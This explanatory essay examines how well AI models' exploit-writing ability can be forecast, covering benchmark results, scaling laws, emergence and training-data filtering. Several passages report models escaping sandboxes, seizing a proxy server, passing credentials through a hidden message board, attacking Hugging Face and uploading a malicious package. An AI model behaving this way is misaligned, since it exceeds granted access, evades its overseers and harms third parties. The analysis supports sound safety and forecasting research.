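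A few transcripts are weak evidence, and Sonnet 4.6 scored low anyway. Without the two bugs, it gained at least partial control in 12.0% of runs and wrote a full exploit in 0.8%, according to *Firefox 147*, a web page that lists the values in Anthropic's charts.

The same page shows that without the two bugs, Mythos Preview still gained at least partial control in 85.2% of runs, compared with 84% before, but its rate of full exploits fell from 72% to 4.4%. Much of the jump in full exploits therefore depended on those two bugs. A forecaster could have judged the model's skill correctly and still been far off about its score, because the score depended heavily on which bugs were in the test.

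Later models improved most at finishing. Anthropic tested Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5 on the standard version of the Firefox test and on ExploitBench, and added Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. The models below are ordered by ability, not by date, so Opus 4.8 comes before Mythos Preview even though it is newer.

| Model | Firefox: at least partial control | Firefox: full exploit | ExploitBench: average capabilities out of 16 | ExploitBench: full exploits in 410 runs |
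|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 68.8% | 8.8% | 5.56 | 2 |
| Opus 5 | 87.2% | 52.4% | 10.14 | 99 |
| Mythos 5 | 90.0% | 88.4% | 10.80 | 132 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 98.0% or more | 98.0% | 12.61 | 222 |

Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, the rate of partial control in Firefox rose by about a quarter while the rate of full exploits rose sixfold, as one would expect if gains compound. On ExploitBench, full exploits went from 2 to 99, but the average number of capabilities also nearly doubled, so Opus 5 had improved substantially in the middle of the chain as well as at the end. Anthropic did not deliberately train Opus 5 on security tasks and thinks its skill at them probably came from general improvement.

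The gap between starting and finishing also appears when models have to find the flaws themselves. In a newer version of the OSS-Fuzz test, with about 830 entry points, Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 each caused at least a crash on 79% to 80% of targets, but they reached the top grade on 4, 13 and 17 targets respectively.

By September, ExploitBench itself was saturated. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100% for that model and 78.5% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, with credit for partial progress. OpenAI then built a new test from 20 V8 vulnerabilities found between June and August 2026 and counted only successful code execution. GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%, or 11.5% when it hit fewer turn limits. The newer model's relative lead is much larger on the second test, but that test uses newer vulnerabilities as well as a stricter scoring rule.

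Memory may have helped on the older test. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes a task in which the model failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different known flaw, and used that instead. This is another way around a hard step, and the formula for independent steps does not account for it.

### Why the skill is hard to separate from useful work

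Repairing a software flaw and exploiting it require much the same understanding, so it is hard for a developer to keep a model's coding skill while leaving out the ability to write exploits. To repair a flaw properly, an engineer has to reproduce it, trace its cause, find out which inputs can reach it and judge how much harm it could do. An exploit writer has to do all of this too, and the work differs only near the end, when the attacker builds an exploit instead of a fix.

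A patch can help attackers as well as defenders, because it shows where the flaw was. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) describes tests in which Mythos started from flaws that already had patches. It built eight working exploits from 18 Firefox patches. It also crashed the system with 18 of 21 kernel flaws and created eight exploits, the slowest of which took about 5.7 hours. Most real attacks use known flaws in systems that haven't been updated, so a model that speeds up exploit development gives organisations less time to install each update.

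Defenders have good reasons to want the same ability, since an exploit is the most convincing evidence that a flaw matters. Lee and Brumley point out that a security team must judge how serious each report is, reproduce the flaw in software that customers are using, and decide what to fix first. If a model can turn one reported crash into full control of the program but can do nothing with another, the team knows which to fix first.

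Anthropic's safeguards reflect this overlap by blocking certain requests while leaving the underlying skill in place. They let Opus 5 search source code for flaws, because customers need this to write secure software, but block the same search in compiled programs, because attackers are more likely to want that. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic classed exploit development as "high risk dual use", meaning it could cause significant harm but also has some legitimate purposes.

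Models can be better at exploiting vulnerabilities than at fixing them, even though both tasks draw on the same understanding of code. The security company Endor Labs tests whether agents can fix vulnerabilities in real code without breaking it. Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 with stronger safeguards, produced working code in 59.8% of tasks but a secure fix in only 19.0%. This may be partly because a fix has to close every route an attacker could use and keep the rest of the program running, while an exploit needs only one route.

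Repair skills are improving too. Using the same benchmark, Compagna (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra made secure fixes in 34.1% of tasks, up from 20.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Fable 5.1 scored 36.9%, which may understate the underlying model's ability because its safeguards pass some security requests to the older Opus 4.8.

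## By-product of general training, or trained by accident

Carlini and colleagues attribute Mythos Preview's skill at exploits to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which produced it without being planned to. If they are right, anyone who follows general progress, including people outside the company, has some basis for predicting such skills. But the skill may instead have come from particular data or training tasks that taught it unintentionally. In that case the best evidence would be in the developer's training plan, which outsiders rarely see.

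### What developers say about their training

Anthropic wrote that it had not "explicitly" trained Mythos Preview to have these abilities. That rules out training aimed at exploits, but the model could still have learned from descriptions of exploits in its training text, or from coding tasks that happened to involve a vulnerability.

Anthropic has made a stronger claim about later models. In the release announcement for Opus 5, which Willison (2026) quotes in *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, the company says it "intentionally avoided" training either that model or its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on security tasks. Doing so requires identifying those tasks and leaving them out. But the claim covers only tasks and doesn't rule out text about security in the training data. According to Anthropic, Opus 5 learned from public web pages, public and private datasets, and material generated by other models.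 Security researchers have published exploits on the web for decades, so Opus 5 was very probably trained on some.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI reported finding such material in its own training while working on Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from October 2026, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Security content and vulnerability-research tasks had "naturally embedded" themselves in its mid-training data, which a model processes between pre-training and post-training, and in its reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises and earns rewards. A developer can therefore train a model to hunt for vulnerabilities without deciding to. This doesn't show that the same thing happened at Anthropic or OpenAI, but it makes a statement that a model was "not explicitly" trained for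 a capability a weak assurance.

### A second developer within weeks

AISI favours the by-product view, largely because of what it found when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It published those tests on April 30, 2026, about three weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports the results on AISI's 95 capture-the-flag tasks. The harder tasks cover exploiting memory flaws, attacking cryptography, and reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does).

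| Model | Success rate on expert tasks |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 68.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.6% |

The gap between the top two models is within the margin of error, and each is about 20 points ahead of the other model from the same company. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's conclusion that the recent gains are not limited to one model family. If hacking skill is a by-product of better autonomy, reasoning and coding, more jumps could follow quickly from any developer whose models improve in those ways. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that both models exceeded AISI's earlier estimates of the rate of progress, but that it is unclear whether progress has become permanently faster.

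But as Epoch AI pointed out, GPT-5.5 matched an early snapshot of Mythos Preview, not the stronger April version. On Epoch AI's index of about fifteen security benchmarks, the April version was seven months ahead of the earlier trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), while GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). So GPT-5.5 also beat the trend, but probably by less than the April version did.

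The by-product view predicts that models from two companies would improve at the same time, as they did, but similar training could also explain it. Both companies train on much of the same public text, and both have come to rely on reinforcement learning with tasks that a program can check. If some of those tasks teach hacking, both companies' models would have learned it at around the same time. AISI's comparison is good evidence against explanations that involve only Anthropic, such as a special security dataset. It is much weaker evidence about whether the improvement came from general ability or from a training method that the whole industry uses.

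### Similar general ability, different skill at exploits

Opus 5 is a better test, because Anthropic says it kept security tasks out of the model's training. Its hacking skill still rose, which suggests that general training can produce such skill. Besides the sixfold rise in full exploits on the Firefox test, Opus 5 caused at least a crash on twice as many OSS-Fuzz targets as Opus 4.8. Anthropic also ran nine scenarios from CyScenarioBench, which require a model to carry out a multi-stage attack on a network with defensive monitoring and simulated employees. Opus 5 completed 33.7% and Opus 4.8 completed 24.4%.

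The comparison with Mythos 5 is harder for the by-product view to explain. Anthropic considers Opus 5 about as good as Mythos 5 at AI research, and on many general tests Opus 5 equals or beats the larger model. Willison noted that Opus 5 led the Artificial Analysis leaderboard on its release day, ahead of Fable 5, the safeguarded version of Mythos 5. If security skill depended only on general ability, the two models should be about equally good at security work. They are nearly equal at finding flaws, but Mythos 5 is much better at writing exploits, and it completed 47.0% of the CyScenarioBench scenarios. However, AISI judged the two similarly capable of attacking small simulated networks.

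Mythos 5 may be stronger in some general way that ordinary benchmarks miss, or it may have had more security material in its training. The statement about avoiding such tasks doesn't rule out the second explanation, because it covers only Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Whatever the reason, a forecaster who knew only the two models' general scores would have predicted well which flaws they could find, but poorly how often they could exploit them.

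Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, may be a more extreme case. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested it for the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* connects K3's weakness at exploits with an accusation by the US science adviser Michael Kratsios. He alleged that Moonshot had "distilled" Anthropic's Fable, meaning it had used Fable's best outputs as training data for K3. If that is true, K3 might have gained more in general skill than in hacking because Fable's safeguards block most exploit work, so its outputs would contain plenty of good code but very few exploits. However, the allegation is disputed, and a weakness at exploits could have other causes.

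### How ordinary tasks could teach hacking

In August 2026, Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control* suggested that reinforcement learning may have accidentally made OpenAI's and Anthropic's models better at hacking. Suppose a model needs a file to finish a report but lacks permission to open it. If it stops and flags the problem, it may get no reward. If it finds a stray password, opens the file and finishes the report, it gets the reward, and the training algorithm makes it more likely to look for passwords next time. Over thousands of such tasks, the model would get a lot of practice at exploring systems, testing their limits and getting around barriers, even if none of the tasks mentioned security.

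Something close to this happened at OpenAI. On May 8, 2026, a model in training had to work on a spreadsheet that linked to files on Google Drive, which its sandbox blocked. The model began probing the sandbox and tried to break into the proxy server, the gateway that let models download software packages but kept them off the rest of the internet. It failed, but it found a way to leave messages on the server, and other models started using these messages to communicate. On June 26, an agent took full control of the server. OpenAI's staff noticed about a week later, when the server crashed. They wiped it, fixed the flaws and resumed training, but the models broke in again within days. Around then, the models also began attacking the AI platform Hugging Face.

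These events show models hacking during training, but it is less clear whether training made them better at it. The first takeover came seven weeks after the first attempt and the second took only days, as one would expect if the models were learning. However, OpenAI's Michael Dalton said that in the second episode the agents were using their message board to share credentials and techniques. An agent that reads another agent's tip gets further without any change to its weights. OpenAI could check whether training improved the models' hacking by giving model snapshots from before and after these weeks the same security test, with no messages to read. It would also need to know whether the agents that got past the barriers earned higher rewards.

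Another difficulty is that much of the evidence about accidental training concerns what models are willing to do, not how skilled they are. Anthropic investigated four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during security tests. In the most serious, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository while reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not. Anthropic searched its training data for the source of this biased reasoning and found no single cause. Some reinforcement learning transcripts contained the same kind of reasoning, but it did not become more common as training continued.

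Willingness and skill can also move in opposite directions. In a simulated task based on these incidents, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Mythos 5.1, even though Mythos 5.1 is better at writing exploits. Anthropic says it has renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that encourage misaligned behaviour, a tacit admission that some do. Removing them may leave a model's hacking skill unchanged.

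Anthropic also scanned about 481 million transcripts, including some from reinforcement learning, and found no further incidents as serious as these four. The first stage of the scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, so it could easily have missed a model that got around a barrier inside its own sandbox. A search for rewarded shortcuts of that kind would provide better evidence about accidental training.

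### Attempts to remove the skill

Developers have also tried to remove hacking skill from a model or prevent it from forming. These attempts are the closest thing to experiments on where the skill comes from.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 a week after it announced Project Glasswing. The post *Anthropic releases Opus 4.7* quotes the company's statement that it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, meaning to lower them more than its other abilities. The statement describes an attempt and gives neither the method nor the extent of its success, but ITPro took it to mean that Anthropic had actively toned those capabilities down.

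Opus 4.7 did better than Opus 4.6 across a range of general benchmarks, while its cyber skill stayed at a similar level, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary of the system card in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*. This could mean that Anthropic's effort to reduce cyber skill worked, but it could also mean that the general improvement was too small to affect security work, or that the model had become less persistent. Opus 4.7 tended to give up early on ExploitGym, so Anthropic's effort may have changed how hard the model tries more than what it can do. Choosing between these explanations would require scores for the same model without the reduction. The effort can't have removed very much skill, since Opus 4.7 still solved almost half of AISI's expert tasks.

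Moonshot did make this kind of comparison. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*), it removed security material from the training data and reinforcement learning environments but kept general coding tasks. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (The Indian Express) reports that K3.1 Pro then scored 81.0% on the company's internal test of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. A similar version without these measures scored 90.5%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33%.

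| | Security material left in | Security material removed |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33% (presumably unfiltered) | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 81.0% |

Removing the material lowered the hacking score by 9.5 points, about a sixth of the improvement over K3. The effect looks larger in terms of failures, because the filtered model failed twice as often as the unfiltered one (19% against 9.5%). But most of the improvement remained, so Moonshot would have missed most of the rise if it had tried to predict K3.1 Pro's score only by counting the security tasks in its training plan. This is probably the best public evidence for the by-product view.

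It is weaker than it looks, however, because K3 and K3.1 Pro differ in more than their security data. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that the newer model is built on the same base and had substantially more reinforcement learning, spread over hundreds of kinds of task. Moonshot removed material from the later stages of training, so the model presumably kept what the base had learned about security from its pre-training text. The extra practice on other tasks may have made the model much better at using that knowledge, and a model that had never read about exploits might have gained far less from it. If so, the skill needed both the knowledge and the practice, and there is no single answer to how much of it came from general training and how much from security data.

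The filter also provides little evidence about the kind of accidental training that Understanding AI describes. Moonshot looked for security material. A task like OpenAI's spreadsheet would probably have passed through because it looks like ordinary office work, but a model could still learn from it to get around a barrier. Some of the 81% could have come from tasks like that.

It is also unclear how similar Moonshot's "similar version" was. Training results vary by chance, as Baherwani and colleagues saw in their repeated runs of small models, so a 9.5-point difference between two single runs might be partly luck.

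A controlled experiment would start several copies of a model from the same point, then train some on the security material and others on an equal amount of unrelated work. It would include enough repeats to show how much the results vary by chance. Other copies would have the security material filtered out from the beginning of pre-training, to test how much early exposure to it matters. Afterwards, the researchers could give every copy a little security practice. If the filtered copies caught up almost at once, they already had most of the skill, and removing the material had only hidden it.

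Testing for accidental training requires a different experiment, in which the tasks stay the same and the rewards vary. One group of models would be rewarded for finishing a task by any means, and the other only for finishing it without getting around a barrier. If the first group became better at exploits than the second, the difference in rewards would be the cause.

This would be very expensive with frontier models, especially for versions of the experiment that require new pre-training. Small models are much cheaper to train, but if they can't write exploits under any conditions, the experiment will show no difference between them.

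## Predicting abilities from training scale and from signs inside training

Before training a large model, developers train many small ones to forecast how the large one will perform. These forecasts are fairly accurate for the model's average error at predicting text, but much less reliable for what it will be able to do. Researchers have mostly tested forecasts of ability on tasks far simpler than writing an exploit.

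### What a scaling law predicts

In pre-training, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its loss is the average of −ln(probability) over the tokens that actually came next, so a model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 7 means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among seven equally likely tokens.

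The most widely used scaling law, which Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) set out in *Small-Scale Experiments*, has this form:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here *L* is the loss, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. Researchers fit *A*, *B*, α, β and *E* to the results of smaller models. *E* is the irreducible error, which remains however large the model gets because nobody can predict text perfectly. Training takes about 6*ND* arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed budget has to trade size against data. At the best trade-off, the reducible part of the loss is a power law in the total computation *C*:

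*L* − *E* ∝ *C*^(−αβ/(α+β))

In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated α at 0.34 and β at 0.28 in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. This makes the combined exponent about 0.15, so ten times as much computation removes about 30% of the reducible loss. For their model Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.94, of which 1.69 is irreducible. Ten times the computation would lower the loss to about 1.87.

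The loss is a poor guide to any particular ability because it is an average over all kinds of text. Suppose one token in 100,000 concerns exploits, and a model's loss on those tokens halves from 2 to 1. The model would have learned a lot about exploits, but its average loss would fall by only 0.00001.

### From computation to error, and from error to a score

To forecast a task score, researchers usually take two steps. They use a scaling law to predict the loss of the large model, often its loss on the correct answers to the task, and then use a second curve to turn that loss into a score. The second curve is usually S-shaped:

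score = floor + (ceiling − floor) / (1 + *e*^(*k*(*L* − *L*₀)))

The floor is the score a model would get by guessing, *L*₀ is the loss at which the score is halfway up, and *k* is the steepness of the rise. Akshita Bhagia and colleagues (2024) tested this method in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*. They trained a "ladder" of small models to predict the scores of two larger models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, using about 1% of the larger models' training compute. On four multiple-choice tasks, the predictions were within 2 percentage points of the real scores.

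The step from computation to loss is the more reliable of the two, but it depends on tuning the small models carefully. Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on models with up to 268 million. The results depended mostly on how thoroughly they tuned the hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate. No law was visible when they tried only 4 combinations of settings at each size. A law was visible with 64 combinations but gave poor forecasts, and it became accurate only with 256. Small models are very sensitive to these settings, so a badly tuned one gives a false idea of how much a larger model would improve.

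Long extrapolations are risky even with good tuning. When Lourie and colleagues repeated the fit on different samples of runs, the curves agreed near the data, but the estimates of *E*, which determines where a curve ends up, varied wildly. The same data also supported opposite forecasts when they compared two versions of a standard network design. If each version had its own *E*, the one that did worse in the experiments seemed likely to overtake the other at larger sizes, but if both shared the same *E*, it never did.

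A scaling law also assumes that the training method stays the same, but methods at the frontier change. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ operations in training, and some much less, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*). He credited better algorithms with much of the recent progress. A forecast based only on how much computation Anthropic was using would have underestimated its models.

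The step from loss to score has worse problems. If every small model scores at the floor, their scores can't be used to estimate *L*₀, and the curve could start to rise just beyond the largest of them or never. The relation between loss and score also changes with the training data, which developers often change. Lourie and colleagues rely on earlier work that found that models with equal loss have equal abilities, whatever their size or design, but only if they are trained on the same data. They also cite an earlier finding that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably.

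### The dispute over sharp jumps

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues based their claims about emergence on dozens of tasks on which smaller models of several sizes did no better than chance and larger ones did much better. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of these jumps came from how the tasks were scored.

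"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench tasks appeared under two metrics: an exact match with the right answer, and picking the right option in a multiple-choice question. Neither gives credit for a near miss. When models from the GPT-3 family were rescored on arithmetic by how many digits were wrong, the sudden jump became a gradual improvement. Larger test sets also showed that small models that had seemed unable to do the sums got a few of them right. A harsh enough metric even produced apparent jumps in image-recognition networks.

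Three-digit addition is the usual example of a sudden jump in ability. If every answer has four digits and a model gets each digit right independently and with the same probability, that probability is the fourth root of the share of answers it gets fully right.

| Model size (parameters) | Sums entirely right | Implied accuracy per digit |
|---|---|---|
| 6 billion | 1% | 32% |
| 13 billion | 8% | 53% |
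| 175 billion | 80% | 95% |

The gain in whole-sum accuracy from each doubling of model size seems to rise from about 6 percentage points to about 19, while the gain in per-digit accuracy falls from about 19 points to 11. Part of the visible jump also comes from the lack of any model between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters.

Wei replied in a 2023 blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, that a nearly right answer to a sum is no use to the person who asked for it. Similarly, an exploit that completes nineteen of its twenty steps may crash the browser, but it doesn't give the attacker control. A defender needs to know when whole exploits start to work, even if performance on the individual steps was improving smoothly beforehand.

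A smoother metric can still help a forecaster if it can be converted back into complete successes. This is easy for addition, but for exploits it requires knowing how many steps there are and whether one of them is much harder than the rest. On ExploitBench, the models weaker than Mythos Preview almost never got beyond the sandbox. A partial-credit score would have shown their steady progress towards that barrier, but it would not have helped predict when a model would get past it.

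Some jumps remain even with a smoother metric. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) found that performance on some tasks stayed at chance until the pre-training loss fell below a certain level, even when they used continuous metrics. So Schaeffer and colleagues explained a large share of the reported jumps, but they did not show that a forecaster could have predicted the rest.

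### Forecasts that researchers checked

OpenAI made the best-known advance prediction of a task score, for GPT-4. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how staff took HumanEval, a set of short programming problems with automatic tests, set aside the 15 hardest, and sorted the rest into six levels of difficulty according to how smaller models had done. They then fitted a power law to models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation:

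−(average of ln(pass rate)) = *a* · *C*^(−*k*)

Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI recorded predictions of the model's performance at all six difficulty levels. Most were close, though GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest level.

The choice of quantity on the left matters because −ln(pass rate) can fall smoothly while the pass rate rises sharply. If a task is a chain of steps, −ln(pass rate) is roughly the average number of errors over the whole chain. A model with a pass rate of 1% scores 4.6 on this measure. If each tenfold increase in computation halves that figure, the pass rate rises from 1% to 10%, then to 32% and 56%.

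However, OpenAI could use only problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. This excludes problems that small models never solve, which matter most for anticipating a new ability. The report also describes a test called hindsight neglect, which asks whether a bet was wise regardless of how it turned out. Larger models had been doing worse on this test than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

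Outsiders can't train a series of smaller versions of someone else's model. Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto (2024) used existing public models instead in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They took about 100 models' scores on standard benchmarks and used principal component analysis to compress each model's scores into a few numbers representing its general abilities. The first number accounted for about 80% of the variation between models. They assumed that developers differ only in how efficiently they turn computation into these abilities, and fitted S-shaped curves relating the abilities to performance on harder tasks. Using only the weaker models, they could predict how stronger ones would do on several supposedly emergent tasks. They also predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from tests that involved no agents.

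In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues applied similar ideas to agent benchmarks. They compared six methods by testing their predictions against later results that the methods had not been given. Some methods predicted a model's score directly from its release date or training computation. Others first predicted a general measure, such as the main component of the model's benchmark scores or its rating in human-judged contests, and derived the score from that.

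All these methods assume that models with the same general ability will do about equally well on the task being predicted. This assumption can be badly wrong for writing exploits. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 have similar scores on many general tests but differ widely in their ability to write exploits.

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Charlie Snell and colleagues (2024) used fine-tuning to try to reveal an ability before it would appear naturally. Fine-tuning, which is further training of a trained model on a particular task, lets smaller models do better than chance at that task, and more examples reduce the model size needed. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned models of several sizes on different amounts of data, fitted a curve to the point at which the ability appeared for each amount, and extended the curve to almost no fine-tuning. On four standard benchmarks, they could in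 some cases correctly predict whether models trained with up to four times as much computation would have the ability.

Four times the computation is not far ahead at the frontier, and the method reaches that far only in some cases. Developers also have to name the ability in advance and collect training examples of it. To forecast exploit writing, a developer would have to train its small models to write exploits. That is feasible inside a company with good security, but it is another reason outsiders can't easily check such a forecast.

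### What two successes can tell a forecaster

If a model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, it will almost certainly score zero on a test with 100 attempts. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Shengding Hu and colleagues (2024) addressed this by sampling answers until one passed. The number of attempts gives an estimate of the success rate, even for models that would score zero on a normal test. They predicted a 2.4-billion-parameter model's score on a programming test before training it, with a deviation of 0.05%. Even when measured this way, the success rate on some tasks rose faster than any ordinary scaling law allows.

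Anthropic had the beginnings of such a measurement for exploits in March 2026, when Opus 4.6 wrote two Firefox exploits in several hundred runs. With only two successes, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number of successes is about 0.24 to 7.2, whatever the number of runs. If there were 300 runs, the true success rate could have been between 0.08% and 2.4%, a thirtyfold range.

Suppose a forecaster had assumed that the next model would make half as many errors on each attempt. On the measure OpenAI used for GPT-4, halving the errors means taking the square root of the success rate. The forecaster would then have predicted a success rate between 3% and 16%, depending on where in the interval the true rate lay. Few people would have assumed that errors would fall by a factor of between 11 and 22, as they would have had to for the forecast to reach the 72% that Mythos Preview achieved.

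More runs would have narrowed the confidence interval. The two exploits cost about $4,000, so 25 would have cost around $50,000 at the same rate, a small expense for a frontier developer, and would have reduced the interval from a thirtyfold range to a little over twofold. But a precise figure for one model is only one point on a curve. The forecaster would need similar figures for several earlier or smaller models, which cost more to measure because they succeed less often, and would still have to guess how far along the curve the next model would be. The interval also treats the runs as independent, which they probably weren't, since some Firefox bugs are far easier to exploit than others.

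### When an ability appears during training

All these methods compare finished models. Researchers can also look for signs within a single training run. A forecast made during the run could give the developer time to prepare before it ends.

One difficulty is that when an ability appears depends partly on chance. Baherwani and colleagues found that abilities appeared at different times in otherwise identical training runs. They traced this to attention heads, the parts of a network that determine which earlier words it draws on when predicting the next one. Each ability appeared when certain heads abruptly switched from spreading their attention evenly to focusing on the relevant words. To test whether this switch was the cause, the researchers took a snapshot of the network from just before the ability appeared and replaced the attention patterns of up to 16 heads with those from the next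 snapshot. This was enough to produce most of the ability.

They then built an artificial task in which each output depended on 3 of 16 inputs. The network's loss stayed flat for long periods and then dropped suddenly each time the network learned which inputs mattered for one of the outputs. When they nudged the network's attention towards the right inputs, it learned the whole task smoothly and almost at once, so the delay had come from finding those inputs.

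This helps reconcile the two sides of the dispute over jumps. Earlier work cited by Baherwani and colleagues found that models of a given size tend either to solve a task reliably or to fail completely, depending on their random starting point, and that the share that solve it grows with size. The average over many runs can therefore rise smoothly while each run jumps, but a frontier developer sees only its own single run. Luck probably matters most for abilities that a model can only just learn, since all ten runs at each of the two largest sizes learned the repetition task.

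The patching experiment can't serve as a forecast, because the researchers had to take the attention patterns from a later snapshot. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, looked for an earlier sign. He studied induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence. After seeing "A B" once, a network with this ability predicts "B" when it meets "A" again. This takes two kinds of attention head. The first, a previous-token head, records which token came before each token. The second uses this record to find the earlier "A" and copy what followed it. The previous-token head has to form first, so Howe used it as a precursor.

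He trained 30 tiny networks that differed only in their random starting points. Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm went off when a score for the previous-token head reached 0.10, a median of 975 steps before induction appeared, or about 15% of the training up to that point. The networks learned induction in almost the same order as their alarms went off (rank correlation 0.977, 95% confidence interval 0.911 to 0.995).

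A simple rule based on the training loss had the same correlation, but its median lead was only 50 steps, so it was detecting the ability as it appeared. Gradual improvement in the networks' behaviour was no better as a warning, since its correlation with the timing was −0.03. This suggests that a partial-credit score will not always show a jump in advance.

Howe's forecasts were also fairly precise. For 15 networks that he had not used to set the rule, he predicted windows 300 steps wide, and the ability appeared within the window every time. Guessing the full range of the 30 runs would have given a window of 1,750 steps. He then fixed the rule in advance and tried it on two new set-ups. It was right for all 10 networks in one and 9 of 10 in the other.

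The precursor failed in a test he designed to produce false alarms. He created an artificial language in which noting the previous token was useful even without induction, and trained ten networks that could not develop induction. The precursor appeared in all ten. A stricter criterion, which also required some improvement in the network's behaviour, gave no false alarms in the 33 networks he built without the ability, though this result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 9%.

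The fixed lead of 975 steps also did not hold when he changed the training settings. For instance, halving the learning rate made the gap between the alarm and the ability 2.3 times as long. He replaced the fixed lead with a proportional rule, under which the ability will appear at between 1.11 and 1.36 times the step at which the alarm went off. The new rule passed a further test on five networks, but it is much less precise. An alarm at step 5,500 gives a window from about step 6,100 to step 7,480, which is almost as wide as the full range of the original 30 runs.

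Howe acknowledges that his experiments are far from frontier models. He studied one ability with a known precursor and ran everything on a single consumer graphics card. Exploit development probably depends on many circuits, and nobody knows its precursor. A frontier developer also has only one training run on which to set an alarm, and can't test the alarm for false positives without otherwise identical models that lack the ability.

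### Perplexity as a yardstick for slowing down

In November 2026, scaling laws became part of a policy proposal. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss (also called log-perplexity) of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on its internal code. GPT-3.5's loss was about 0.99 and GPT-4's was about 0.91. The company saw powerful new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics in models with a loss below 0.8, and a model at about 0.76 began to solve major open problems in mathematics.

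Pachocki expects more such abilities at about 0.68 to 0.70, but writes that he doesn't know what they will be and that OpenAI may not be testing for them. He also writes that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at the earlier levels. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made the same point more bluntly in a comment that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. A falling loss is therefore a reason to expect new abilities, but it doesn't indicate which ones.

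Pachocki proposes that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. OpenAI's leaders took up the idea on November 30 in *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ". They want the condition for passing the first limit to focus on whether people can still monitor the models. Neither document says where that limit should be, and PYMNTS notes in *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* that Pachocki set no date.

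Loss is attractive for forecasting because it doesn't saturate as benchmarks do, and a developer can measure it without knowing which abilities to look for. But Pachocki admits several weaknesses. Companies use different data, so their figures are hard to compare, as Microsoft's AI chief also objected. Nobody knows the irreducible error, so as models approach it, ever smaller changes in loss may correspond to ever larger changes in ability. Perplexity also doesn't measure what models gain from reasoning step by step before they answer.

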